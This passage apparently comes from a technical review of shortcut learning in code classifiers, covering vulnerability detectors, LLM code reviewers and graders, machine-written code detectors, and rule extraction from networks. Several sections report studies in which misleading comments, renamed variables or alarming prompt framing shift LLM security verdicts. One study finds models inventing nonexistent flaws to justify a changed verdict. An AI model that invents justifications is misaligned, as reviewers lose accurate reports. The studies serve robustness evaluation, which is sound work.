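The team built two datasets around the same 24,747 flawed functions from open-source projects. One adds 19,418 patched versions and the other adds 19,418 unrelated safe functions. They fine-tuned five models with about seven or eight billion parameters on each dataset, once with labels alone and once with labels and explanations. GPT-5.4 generated the explanations from the correct label, the type of flaw and the developer's description of the change.

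The results for Qwen3-8B are typical of most of the models:

| Safe examples in training | Safe examples in testing | Explanations in training | Flawed functions flagged | Safe functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | No | 84.4% | 22.8% |
| Unrelated | Patched | No | 97.5% | 94.4% |
| Patched | Patched | No | 72.4% | 62.5% |
| Unrelated | Unrelated | Yes | 61.2% | 26.7% |
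| Unrelated | Patched | Yes | 63.4% | 59.7% |
| Patched | Patched | Yes | 49.3% | 43.0% |

A model trained with unrelated safe functions and no explanations distinguished flawed functions from unrelated safe ones fairly well, but it also flagged nearly every patched function. Its F1 on the patched test was 73%, the same score it would get by flagging every function.

Memorization may partly explain the size of this failure. The same model flagged 84% of flawed functions in one test and 97% in the other, so the two test sets apparently contained different flawed functions. If some of the flawed functions in the patched test were also in the model's training data, their patched versions would have been near-copies of training examples labelled vulnerable. The model trained on patched pairs avoids this problem because Huang and colleagues kept each pair together when they divided the data. That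 model still flagged 62% of patched functions, only ten percentage points below its rate for flawed ones.

Training on explanations reduced the false alarm rate on patched code from 94% to 60%, which the team presents as a sign of greater robustness. But the model also flagged far fewer flawed functions. The gap between the rates at which it flagged flawed and patched functions, which measures how well it distinguishes them, rose only from 3.1 to 3.7 percentage points. Across all five models, the gap was 2 to 3 points without explanations and 3 to 6 with them, so the main effect of the training was that the models flagged fewer functions of either kind.

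Wrong labels also limit how well any model could do here. Huang and colleagues drew their functions from DiverseVul, PrimeVul and a third collection, which they accepted because more than half the labels in each are correct. In their audit, Zhang and Chen did not confirm many of the DiverseVul labels. If the original function was never vulnerable, the patch removed no flaw, and a model should classify both versions the same way.

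The evidence for the other two symptoms is modest. Without explanations, Qwen3-8B's F1 rose from 50% on pairs with the smallest textual changes to 63% on those with the largest changes tested. Across individual pairs, however, similarity correlated only very weakly with correct answers (−0.03 to −0.07 for the five models). The team acknowledges that small patches are also harder for human experts to judge. Seven kinds of behaviour-preserving edit, including renaming and extra whitespace, lowered F1 by 3.9 to 7.2 percentage points without explanations and mostly by about one point or less with them. The new names were random, so these figures may understate how much the models rely on particular names.

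### Unused code and a programmer's identity

In authorship attribution, layout and naming can be core features, but a model can still learn spurious ones. Arp and colleagues tested two attribution methods on C++ programs by 204 entrants in Google Code Jam, a programming contest. To save time, contestants often paste a personal template of ready-made code into every entry, whether or not they need it. Deleting the unused parts does not change what the program does.

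When Arp and colleagues deleted unused code from the test files only, the accuracy of both methods fell by 48%. When they also deleted it from the training files and retrained the models, accuracy was only 6% to 7% below its original level. The original models had relied heavily on the unused code in the templates, even though models could identify authors almost as well from the rest of the code. This fits the theory that training favours the easier feature.

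Whether a template is a spurious feature depends on what the classifier is used for. A template is good evidence of who wrote another entry in the same contest, but it doesn't help identify the author of a program written at work, where nobody would paste it in.

### Training models to ignore names and layout

Deleting the shortcut before training worked well for templates because a tool can find unused code. Layout is just as easy to standardise. Imgrund and colleagues retrained LineVul on functions they had put into a uniform style. Its balanced accuracy on reformatted test functions rose from about 59% to 68%. More importantly, it rose from 50%, no better than guessing, to 64% on a separate collection of flaws from Chromium and Debian.

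Standardising the layout did not remove every shortcut, since renaming the variables and deleting the comments still lowered the retrained LineVul's score to 56%. The model also scored 84% on test functions in their original layout, much higher than on the uniform layout it had been trained on. The original layout evidently still helped it, but the team does not explain how. Splitting the code into separate tokens before training gave more consistent results, between 60% and 65% on every version, but only 55% on the separate collection.

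Rahman and colleagues tried to cancel the influence of names without removing them. Their method, CausalVul, estimates what the model would predict for a function if its names had nothing to do with the label. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" stands for setting something by intervention instead of merely observing it, the estimate is

P(label | do(function)) = Σ P(label | function, names) × P(names)

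where the sum runs over different sets of names. Suppose a model gives a function a 90% chance of being vulnerable when it comes with names typical of vulnerable code, and a 30% chance with names typical of safe code. If both kinds of name are equally common, the estimate is 60%, whichever names the function really has.

To compute this, the team gives the model two inputs. The first is the usual internal representation of the function. The second comes from the network's early layers, which tend to capture superficial features, and represents a different function with the same label and some of the same names. This encourages the model to use the second input for any information the names carry about the label. At prediction time, the model combines the function under test with each of 40 randomly chosen training functions and averages the results. The same procedure works for the names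 of library functions.

CausalVul raised F1 on ordinary test data by up to 0.05 on Devign and 0.03 on BigVul. The largest improvement that Rahman and colleagues report on unseen data is 200%, for a model trained on BigVul and tested on Devign. Its F1 rose from 0.07 to 0.21, but flagging every function in Devign would score about 0.65. With Devign for training and BigVul for testing, the best F1 rose from 0.11 to 0.13, while flagging every function would score about 0.11. CausalVul made the models depend less on certain names, but they still could not reliably find flaws in unfamiliar code.

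The method requires researchers to decide in advance which features to cancel. It also requires the representation of the function to contain the core features already, which the team assumes but did not verify. The method gave only partial protection against the edits that had revealed the problem. When variable names were typical of the opposite class, causal training raised CodeBERT's F1 from 0.22 to 0.23 on BigVul and from 0.52 to 0.58 on Devign.

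Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Project-Specific Bias in Neural Code Models*, looked for spurious names by measuring how closely each word is tied to particular projects. For a word and a label, they multiply the share of the word's occurrences that have this label by a term that grows as the word becomes rarer across projects:

score = P(label | word) × log(number of projects / number of projects containing the word)

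In a collection of 700 projects, a variable name that occurs in only two of them, and in vulnerable code 90% of the time, would score 0.9 × log(350), or about 5.3. A library function that occurs in half the projects, and in vulnerable code 60% of the time, would score 0.6 × log(2), or about 0.4. The variable name predicts the label better in training but is unlikely to help in a new project.

The team then used integrated gradients to see which words influenced CodeBERT's predictions. Names that developers made up for their own functions, variables and macros accounted for 52% of the vocabulary but 87% of the most influential 1% of words. In 48% of the test functions, the three most influential words were all names of this kind.

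Their remedy, Batch Partition Regularization, does not require a list of suspect names. Networks learn from small batches of examples, usually chosen at random, but Li and colleagues put functions with similar control flow in the same batch. They trained the network to represent two functions in a batch alike if they had the same label, giving more weight to pairs with more similar control flow. This was meant to make the network rely on the logic that the functions share, since their names differ. They combined this with adversarial training, which adds edited copies of functions to the training data.

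They trained on code from 700 GitHub projects and tested on other functions from the same projects and on 200 unseen projects. These are the accuracies for vulnerability detection, averaged over five runs:

| Training | Same projects | Unseen projects | Unseen projects, edited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.7% | 64.0% | 61.5% |
| Adversarial | 82.1% | 64.5% | 63.3% |
| Adversarial with Batch Partition Regularization | 82.8% | 64.7% | 64.8% |

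With the new method, edits to the code no longer lowered the network's accuracy. But the method raised accuracy on unseen projects only 0.2 percentage points above what adversarial training had achieved. On a second task, predicting variable types, adding it to adversarial training lowered accuracy on unseen projects from 54.0% to 53.5%.

A gap of 18 percentage points between familiar and unseen projects therefore remained. Names may not be the main reason, because projects also differ in the libraries they use and the kinds of mistakes their developers make. A network that ignored every name would still have to handle those differences.

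## Comments, names and wording in language models that judge code

A developer can ask a general-purpose language model whether code is vulnerable, correct or machine-written without training a classifier, but shortcuts arise differently in such a model than in a fine-tuned one. A fine-tuned model can learn a link between certain names and a label from bias in one dataset, as Chen, Sun and colleagues found in *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), and a researcher can search that dataset for the link. A prompted model has no such dataset, having learned from a huge mixture of code and prose. In that mixture, comments usually describe the code beside them and names usually fit their purpose, so relying on them works most of the time.

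Researchers test this reliance by changing the text in or around the code, without changing what the code does, and checking whether the verdict changes. A changed verdict is not always an error, because a flaw is often a gap between what the programmer intended and what the code does, and a comment can be evidence of that intention.

### The same code with a different introduction

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, five open and three commercial, whether pieces of code were safe or vulnerable. The code included 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, the patched version of each, and 2,212 vulnerable snippets in Java and Python. The prompt also described the code's author, the purpose or stakes of the review, or the result of an earlier check. Each description had a reassuring and an alarming version, and the team tried two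 wordings of each.

They divided the difference in recall between the reassuring and alarming versions by the recall with a neutral prompt. If a model finds 60% of flaws with the neutral prompt, 50% with the reassuring one and 70% with the alarming one, the relative difference is 20/60, or 33%. The table gives the averages and the difference in percentage points for two kinds of flaw.

| What the prompt varied | Relative difference in recall | Flaws that require reasoning | Flaws with a visible pattern |
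|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose or stakes | 33.2% | 24.5 points | 21.4 points |
| Earlier result | 23.5% | 16.8 points | 10.5 points |
| Author | 18.4% | 17.0 points | 8.6 points |

Detecting a division by zero requires working out which values can reach the division, while a double free often has a visible pattern. The models' verdicts on divisions by zero were probably less certain, so the introduction could change them more easily.

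Of the 144 differences in recall, 133 were statistically significant, but not all were in the same direction. Every model flagged more code when the purpose or stakes sounded alarming. But GPT-5.2 found fewer flaws when told explicitly that an earlier check had found the code vulnerable. The description of the code's author affected open models about six times as much as commercial ones.

The alarming versions did not make the models better at finding flaws. Across models and conditions, each additional percentage point of recall came with about one additional point in the false positive rate. Precision stayed between 0.49 and 0.55 on the PrimeVul pairs, where half the functions are vulnerable. The models could hardly tell the vulnerable functions from their patched versions under any prompt, so flagging more code was bound to raise both rates.

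Shahriar and colleagues also checked whether a model that switched to "vulnerable" had found the real flaw. In one condition, GPT-5.2 correctly flagged nine vulnerable functions that it had called safe with the neutral prompt. It named the real flaw in two of them, was partly right in two and was wrong in five. In one of those five, the program could crash because nothing checked for duplicate names, but the model reported a dangling pointer that did not exist. The team describes similar behaviour in all eight models. Nine cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the prompt limited explanations to ten words, which may have made them worse.

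### Comments inside the code

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) reports a much smaller effect from comments. Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known flaw, and gave eight models versions that differed only in their comments. Without comments, the five commercial models detected 89% to 96% of the flaws and the three open ones 53% to 72%. Comments that falsely presented the code as safe changed detection rates by −4 to +5 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

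Accurate comments, which included explicit warnings about the flaw, also made little difference. They raised the commercial models' detection rates by three points at most, though there was little room for improvement. The open models' results differed on 22 to 29 of the 100 programs when the comments were misleading, but the models newly detected about as many flaws as they newly missed. Thornton ran each test only once, so these changes may be random variation.

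The two studies may seem to disagree because they tested different kinds of code. Thornton used short, complete programs and confirmed that conventional analysis tools could detect every flaw. Shahriar and colleagues used code from real projects, and PrimeVul functions often lack the context needed to judge whether they are vulnerable. They also found that the introduction had less effect on the detection of flaws with a visible pattern. Surrounding text may therefore matter most when the code alone doesn't settle the answer, though neither study tested this directly.

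The studies also measured different things. Thornton counted a detection only if the model's answer contained a keyword for the type of flaw, so an answer that changed to "vulnerable" without such a keyword would not count. All 100 programs were vulnerable, so the experiment could not show whether comments changed the number of false alarms.

Thornton advises against deleting comments before a review because DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% when the misleading comments were removed. This is weak evidence that comments help, because the model also scored 89% on the original programs without comments, and Thornton's test found no significant difference between that and the 93%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 scored higher when the misleading comments were removed.

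### Renamed variables, methods and classes

Johnson, Fomina and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, tested 22 models on the OWASP Benchmark, a public suite of more than 2,000 Java test cases. They ran the models on the original code and again after renaming its variables, methods and classes. These are the results for the ten best models:

| Model | Precision, original | Precision, renamed | Recall, original | Recall, renamed |
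|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| o3-mini | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Deepcoder (14B) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| CodeGemma (7B) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
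| CodeLlama (70B) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

F1 fell for seven of the ten models, but never by more than 0.06. Renaming caused far larger losses in some fine-tuned detectors. The three reasoning models from OpenAI, which had the highest F1 scores, changed by at most 0.03. Differences this small could be due to chance.

The test is not very informative for several of the weaker models. In a suite where half the cases are vulnerable, a model that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1. GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 2 and CodeLlama were close to this on the original code, which leaves few verdicts that renaming could change. Even a clear drop would not necessarily show that a model relies on names, because the suite is public. Models may have seen its test cases in training, and new names could make those cases harder to recognise.

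### Models that grade programs

Language models also judge whether a program performs the required task, for example when no test cases are available. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 on programs from beginner programming contests. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. They removed all comments and then made one change at a time that did not affect how the program ran.

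The table shows how often GPT-4o accepted Python programs as correct. The figures for incorrect programs are 100% minus the accuracy that Moon and colleagues report.

| Change | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| Comment endorsing the program | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| Comment presenting the author as an expert | 84.6% | 39.2% |
| Comment presenting the author as a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% |
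| Comment describing a different task | 60.5% | 17.5% |
| Random letters as variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% |
| Unused function added | 77.7% | 32.8% |

The two columns nearly always rise or fall together. GPT-4o accepted correct programs 48 percentage points more often than incorrect ones before any change, and 43 to 51 points more often after each change. As in Shahriar and colleagues' study, the added text mostly changed how readily the model gave a favourable verdict and had little effect on how well it told good code from bad.

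GPT-4o's accuracy fell most, by 26.7 points, on correct Java programs with a comment describing the wrong task. The endorsing comment had the strongest effect on the open Llama 3.1 models, changing accuracy by 25 points on average for the 70-billion-parameter version and 29 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

Most surprisingly, random variable names raised acceptance in most of the tests, even though they make a program harder for people to read. In further tests with Gemini 2.0 Flash, longer names had a larger effect, and adding more unused functions also made the model more lenient. Moon and colleagues connect this to a known tendency of language models to rate longer answers more highly. They did not test layout.

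They also asked Gemini to write test cases before judging each program. This cut the average effect of the six changes from 8.4 to 4.1 points on incorrect Python programs, but only from 5.2 to 4.2 points on correct ones. It also lowered the model's accuracy on unchanged programs from 71.6% to about 67%.

### When a comment is evidence

A contest program and its task description together determine whether the program is correct. A comment can help a reader understand the code, but it does not affect whether the code is correct. If a judge changes its verdict because of a comment, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. Under the formal definition, the comment adds no information about correctness once the core features are known.

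A single function from a larger project is different because, as Risse and colleagues found, whether it is flawed usually depends on code elsewhere. Suppose a function uses a pointer without checking it, and a comment says that every caller has already done so. If the comment is true, it supplies the missing fact. A careful reviewer would still check the callers if they were available, but would otherwise be right to consider the flaw less likely.

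A comment saying that code is safe is some evidence that it is. The strength of that evidence depends on who wrote the comment and why. Programmers usually write comments to help colleagues, but comments go out of date when the code changes, and someone hiding a flaw has a reason to write a false one. A false comment can also be a reason to suspect a bug, for example if it describes a length check that the code does not contain. Deleting all comments would remove such clues along with the misleading reassurance.

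The result of an earlier scan can be evidence in the same way. Suppose 100 of a project's 1,000 functions are vulnerable, and a scanner flags 80 of these and 180 of the 900 safe ones. A flagged function has a 31% chance of being vulnerable (80 of 260), and an unflagged one has a less than 3% chance (20 of 740). A reviewer who knows this should be more willing to flag the first function than the second. This would increase false alarms among the safe functions that the scanner had flagged.

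This weakens Shahriar and colleagues' argument that the rise in false positives indicates bias because a model using context sensibly would inspect safe functions more closely and find nothing wrong. False positives can also rise when a model treats a warning as evidence, which is sound if the warning comes from a real scan. The earlier result in the experiment had no connection with the code, but the models could not detect that. Similarly, a prompt that stresses the harm of missing a flaw gives a model a legitimate reason to flag more code.

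They also found two behaviors that are harder to defend as sound inference. Models invented flaws to justify a new verdict. Descriptions of the code author's record on efficiency, which has little to do with security, also changed the open models' recall on C and C++ code by 24 points on average, compared with 18 for descriptions of the author's security experience.

Using an earlier result clearly helped in one case in Thornton's study, where giving the models the findings of conventional analysis tools raised detection to 96.9% and recovered 27 of 57 missed flaws. The tools had examined the same code, so their findings contained real information about it. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because Thornton had confirmed beforehand that such tools could detect every flaw, and the test included no safe programs on which they might raise false alarms.

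### Detecting machine-written code

Comments and layout can be core features when the task is to tell whether a person or a machine wrote the code. *AICD Bench* (2026), a benchmark for this task, includes a prompt that tells a language model to consider naming, comments and formatting. The difficulty is finding patterns that hold for machine-written code in general rather than for one collection of samples.

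In *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest on simple measurements of code from a benchmark with 500,000 training samples. The forest reached an F1 of 0.971 on 100,000 test samples, compared with 0.965 for a classifier built on CodeBERT. The most useful measurements were the average indentation in spaces and in tabs, and the share of blank lines.

A classifier that scores well on familiar code can fail on new kinds of code. In the training data for SemEval-2026 Task 13, a competition, 91% of the samples were in Python and all were solutions to algorithmic problems. The test set added five languages as well as research and production code. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier built on GraphCodeBERT had a macro F1 of 98.2 out of 100 on validation data but 25.1 on a sample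 of the test data, worse than random guessing. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for human-written and machine-generated code. The team suspects that the classifier relied on features specific to Python, such as indentation, which is part of the language's syntax.

They instead measured the share of lines that are comments and the share of words in those comments that are verbs. Together with a measure of parsing errors near the end of the file, these scored 64.8 on validation data and 63.9 on test data. The scores are modest, but they stayed similar on new languages.

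The team also found that about 5,000 of the 500,000 training samples began with an artifact, a line containing only the name of the programming language. Chatbots often put this line at the start of a code block, so it is a sign of machine output, but it is useless for detection when a programmer copies only the code.

Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, trained a neural network to detect machine-written code and tried to reduce its dependence on surface features. Among other measures, they trained it to give the same answer when generic tokens replaced names and literal values. Macro F1 still fell from 0.993 on validation data to 0.845 on test data. The network labelled 24% of human-written samples as machine-written, and Chauhan and Nur warn that a person should review its results before any serious decision.

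Their examples of errors include a short human-written function without comments that the network classified as machine-written, and a heavily commented machine-written function that it classified as human-written. Yotkova and colleagues expected the opposite pattern, with verbose comments as a sign of machine writing. Two examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that whether heavy commenting indicates a human or a machine depends on the data.

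*From Tokens to Files*, by Xu, Liu and colleagues (October 2026), separates the contributions of comments, code and layout. The team adapted one copy of a language model to machine-written files and another to human-written ones. Their detector measures how much more probable each token is under the first copy than under the second, and averages this over the file. For most of the machine-written training files, one model summarised a human-written file and another wrote new code from the summary alone. The two classes therefore covered similar content, which removes one source of shortcuts.

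Comments alone gave a ROC AUC of 0.787 and code alone gave 0.744, where 0.5 is chance. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found 47.1% of files with machine-written code, but only 21.4% after the team removed the comments. Layout mattered much less: a separate classifier that used only whitespace reached a ROC AUC of 0.60, and standardising the layout lowered the main detector's score by 3.5 points out of 100. The contrast with Nirob and colleagues' result suggests that the value of whitespace depends heavily on how the collection was built.

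Xu and colleagues found the same dependence when they tested detectors on collections other than the ones they were trained on. On the public benchmark DroidCollection, the best ROC AUC was 0.725 for detectors trained on other data and 0.996 after training on the benchmark's own data. They conclude that most of the differences between the classes in such benchmarks are specific to how each benchmark was made.

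Not every detector needs comments. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (2025) describes a method that still scored about 94 out of 100 on short Python programs with all comments removed. The programs came from a single benchmark of simple tasks, so this does not show how well the method works on ordinary software.

False accusations are a practical concern because the detectors may treat a person's style as evidence of misconduct. Xu and colleagues tested their detector on 19,445 files from projects created before 2022, when few programmers had AI assistance. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of whole files, but the version that highlights individual lines flagged 17% of them. Error rates varied by programming language. The highest was about ten times the average, so programmers who use that language would face far more false accusations.

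## How rules are extracted from a trained network

Most of the experiments described so far either test for a shortcut that someone already suspected or show which parts of one program mattered to a network. Rule extraction tries to describe how the network behaves on all inputs, in a few statements that a person can read and check. If the rule extracted from a malware detector began "harmless if signed", it would suggest that the detector relies on the signing certificate, even if no analyst had thought of that.

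Researchers have worked on extracting rules from trained networks since the late 1980s. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers and explains the usual division of the methods into three types. Decompositional methods extract a rule from each neuron, then combine these rules into one set for the whole network. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and fit a simple model, called a surrogate, to the outputs it produces for a set of inputs. Eclectic methods use information about the neurons but produce rules that link inputs directly to outputs.

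### If-then, M-of-N and trees

An if-then rule assigns a label when all its conditions hold. An invented example is "if the checksum is zero and there is no signing certificate, the file is malicious", which uses features that Coull and Gardner found influential.

An M-of-N rule applies when at least M of N listed conditions hold. For example, a file might count as malicious if it meets at least two of three conditions: a zero checksum, no certificate, and a data section much larger in memory than on disk. This rule replaces three if-then rules, one for each pair of conditions, and a 5-of-10 rule replaces 252.

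A decision tree starts with one question about the file, and each answer leads either to another question or to a classification. Every path from the first question to a classification is an if-then rule. Exactly one path applies to each file, whereas separate if-then rules can overlap and contradict each other.

### Reading rules off neurons

*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) presents a decompositional method for networks that start from existing knowledge. A researcher writes down experts' beliefs as if-then rules and converts them into a network. Training the network on examples corrects the rules, and the method then turns the trained network back into rules.

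Each neuron adds up the weights of the inputs that are on, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. The obvious way to extract rules is to list every set of inputs whose combined weights exceed the threshold, but the number of possible sets doubles with each additional input. Even a search that stopped early produced 322 rules on one molecular biology problem and 364 on another.

Many of those rules differed only in which of several equally weighted inputs they listed, so M-of-N rules could replace them. Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a neuron that has seven inputs, A to G. The weights of A, C and F are close to 6.1, those of the other four are close to 1.1, and the threshold is 10.9. The method has six steps:

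1. Group inputs with similar weights. Here the groups are A, C, F and B, D, E, G.
2. Give every input in a group the group's average weight, 6.1 or 1.1.
3. Remove groups that cannot affect the result. One heavy input and all four light ones add up to only 10.5, while two heavy inputs already reach 12.2, so the light group never matters.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, because the earlier steps may have changed when neurons switch on. This neuron needs no adjustment.
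5. Write the neuron as a weighted rule: it is on if 6.1 × (the number of A, C and F that are on) > 10.9.
6. Remove the weights where possible: the neuron is on if at least 2 of A, C and F are on.

Neurons with two important groups of inputs need more than one rule. Suppose a neuron has four inputs with weight 5.1, three with weight 3.5 and a threshold of 10. It switches on with any two inputs from the first group, one from the first and two from the second, or all three from the second.

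One test problem was to recognise promoters, the short DNA sequences where the reading of a gene begins. The biologists' original rules were so strict that they matched none of the 53 promoters in the data. The trained network had about 3,000 links, and the rules extracted from it were about as accurate as the network on new examples. The extracted rules also left out one of the two main conditions in the original rules, the one about the twist of the DNA, which gave the researchers a finding about the data that they could check.

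However, the fourth step retrains the thresholds, so the rules describe a simplified and adjusted copy of the network. The method also assumes that neurons are always almost fully on or off, and that each neuron keeps the meaning it had in the original rules. Towell and Shavlik acknowledge that networks with random starting weights violate these assumptions, so the method is unsuitable for most code classifiers.

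Later decompositional methods dropped the need for prior rules, but deep networks remained difficult. Hailesilassie (2016), in *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, compared 14 methods, of which only DeepRED was designed for networks with many layers. According to *Bern2Edge* (2026), DeepRED extracts intermediate rules layer by layer, using decision trees to describe the hidden neurons, and a later method, ECLAIRE, made such extraction practical for larger networks.

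### Growing a tree from the network's answers

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced a pedagogical method called TREPAN. Ordinary software for growing decision trees works from a fixed set of labelled examples. Each question divides the set further, so the questions near the bottom rest on very few examples. TREPAN can generate more examples whenever it needs them, because the network supplies the labels:

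1. Replace the label of every training example with the network's output for it.
2. Start with a tree that has a single endpoint, or leaf. At each round, choose the leaf where another question could improve fidelity most.
3. Gather at least 1,000 examples that reach this leaf. If there are too few real ones, generate artificial inputs that fit all the answers on the path to the leaf, and run the network on them.
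4. Find the yes-or-no question that best separates the network's verdicts. Then try to improve it by adding conditions one at a time to form an M-of-N test.
5. Leave a leaf alone once it is very likely that almost all inputs there get the same verdict. Stop entirely when the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 questions in Craven and Shavlik's experiments.

The second step gives each leaf a score:

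score = share of inputs that reach the leaf × (1 − fidelity at the leaf)

If 40% of inputs reach a leaf and the tree matches the network on 95% of them, the leaf's score is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. If 5% of inputs reach another leaf and the tree matches the network on 70% of them, that leaf's score is 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015. TREPAN would therefore expand the first leaf before the second, although the tree matches the network much less closely at the second.

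TREPAN needs only the network's outputs, so it works on any learned model (Craven, 1996, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*). Hailesilassie notes that the number of layers does not affect pedagogical methods such as TREPAN. An outside researcher could apply such a method to a commercial malware detector without access to its weights.

TREPAN's artificial inputs can be unrealistic because it draws each feature's value separately, according to how common that value is in the training data, and so ignores most connections between features. An artificial "file" might combine the section names left by a packer with the long list of imports typical of an unpacked program. Some of the tree's few questions may therefore describe how the network treats files that could not exist. Critics of SHAP raised the same problem about filling in missing features from other files.

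### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity compares a rule with the network, and accuracy compares it with the correct labels. For N test inputs,

fidelity = (number of inputs where the rule's verdict equals the network's) / N

A tree that perfectly matches a bad network is a good description of the network but a bad classifier. How often a tree matches a network limits how much their accuracies can differ. If a network is right on 90% of inputs and a tree matches it on 95% of them, the tree's accuracy must be between 85% and 95%.

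Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks and compared it with C4.5, a standard program that grows trees directly from the labelled data. The table gives their results on test data. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN fidelity where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 90% |
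| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 40% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 58% |
| Party from voting record | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 83% |

On the promoter task, the tree reproduced only about 40% of the network's errors. The network was wrong on 9.4% of inputs and the tree on 12.4%, and they disagreed on 14.3%. With two classes, exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. Subtracting the disagreements from the sum of the two error rates (21.8%) therefore leaves 7.5%, which counts each shared error twice, so both were wrong on about 3.75% of inputs.

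Towell and Shavlik measured how often their extracted M-of-N rules agreed with the network on training examples. On the promoter problem, the rules agreed with it 99% of the time overall, but only 10% of the time when the network was wrong. On a second DNA problem, the rates were 93% and 31%. Towell and Shavlik attribute most of the disagreements to many small weights, which add up but do not appear in the rules.

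A shortcut audit needs the extracted rules to reproduce the network's errors, because a shortcut does harm in the cases where the network is wrong. Someone who wants a good classifier may be glad if the rules leave those errors out. The heart disease and voting results show that extracted rules sometimes preserve the errors, but the overall fidelity figure does not show whether they have.

### What 95% agreement can hide

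Rare verdicts cause a similar problem. In an invented example, a network classifies 60 of 1,000 files as malicious, and a tree extracted from it gives these verdicts:

| | Tree: malicious | Tree: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Network: malicious | 15 | 45 |
| Network: harmless | 5 | 935 |

The tree matches the network on 15 + 935 = 950 files, so its fidelity is 95%. To see how well it describes the "malicious" verdicts, treat the network's output as if it were the correct label:

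- Precision is 15 / 20, or 75%.
- Recall is 15 / 60, or 25%.
- F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / (0.75 + 0.25), or about 0.38.

The tree does not account for three-quarters of the files that the network flags. A tree with no splits that labeled every file harmless would still have a fidelity of 94%.

Other trees with the same 95% fidelity could be much better or worse. If all 50 disagreements were files that only the network flagged, recall would be 10 / 60, or 17%. If all 50 were files that only the tree flagged, recall would be 100% and precision 60 / 110, or 55%. Readers therefore need to know how common each verdict is to interpret a fidelity figure for newer tools, such as TRUSTEE for network-security classifiers or J-Miner for language-model classifiers.

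### Size, coverage and stability

Craven and Shavlik limited their trees to 15 questions because, in some domains, a tree with high fidelity may have to be very large. Even so, on the protein-coding task, TREPAN's 10-question tree was more accurate than C4.5's 155-question tree. Counting questions overstates the difference in size, because an M-of-N question contains several conditions, and TREPAN's tree had 36 conditions in all.

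The size limit affects rare cases most. A leaf that only 1% of inputs reach can never score more than 0.01 under TREPAN's formula, even if the tree disagrees with the network on all of them. A leaf that half the inputs reach scores 0.015 even with a fidelity of 97%, so TREPAN splits it first. If a detector wrongly flags the few harmless programs built with an unusual compiler, the tree may reach its limit before it has a branch for them, and a reader would see no sign of the shortcut.

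Some rules are exact but cover few inputs. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, extract rules from patterns of on and off neurons. All inputs that produce the same pattern go through the same linear calculation, so software can prove that every input in a certain region gets the same classification. In their small example, a network with two inputs assigns class 1 whenever x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. But in larger networks, a readable rule of this kind may cover only one input and a few close neighbours. Patterns in a later layer cover more inputs, but they describe the states of neurons rather than features a person would recognise in a file.

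Extracted trees can also vary with the sample used to grow them. Suppose that the files in a collection with a particular packer's section names are nearly always the ones with very random bytes. A tree grown from one sample might split first on section names, and a tree grown from another might split first on randomness. Both could have the same fidelity, but an analyst would name a different shortcut after reading each. TREPAN uses extra examples so that each split is based on at least 1,000 inputs, which makes chance differences less likely. These examples can't show which of two features the network uses if the two always occur together.

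El Mekkaoui and colleagues list a related measure, consistency, which is whether rules extracted after separate training runs make the same predictions. This is a weaker requirement for an audit, because two rules can make the same predictions using different features.

### Evolved rule sets

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) searches for rules by simulated evolution. The program keeps a population of 100 rule sets and scores each by how often it gives the same answer as the network. It combines parts of the better ones, makes random changes, and repeats this for 200 generations. An optional second goal favours rule sets with fewer conditions.

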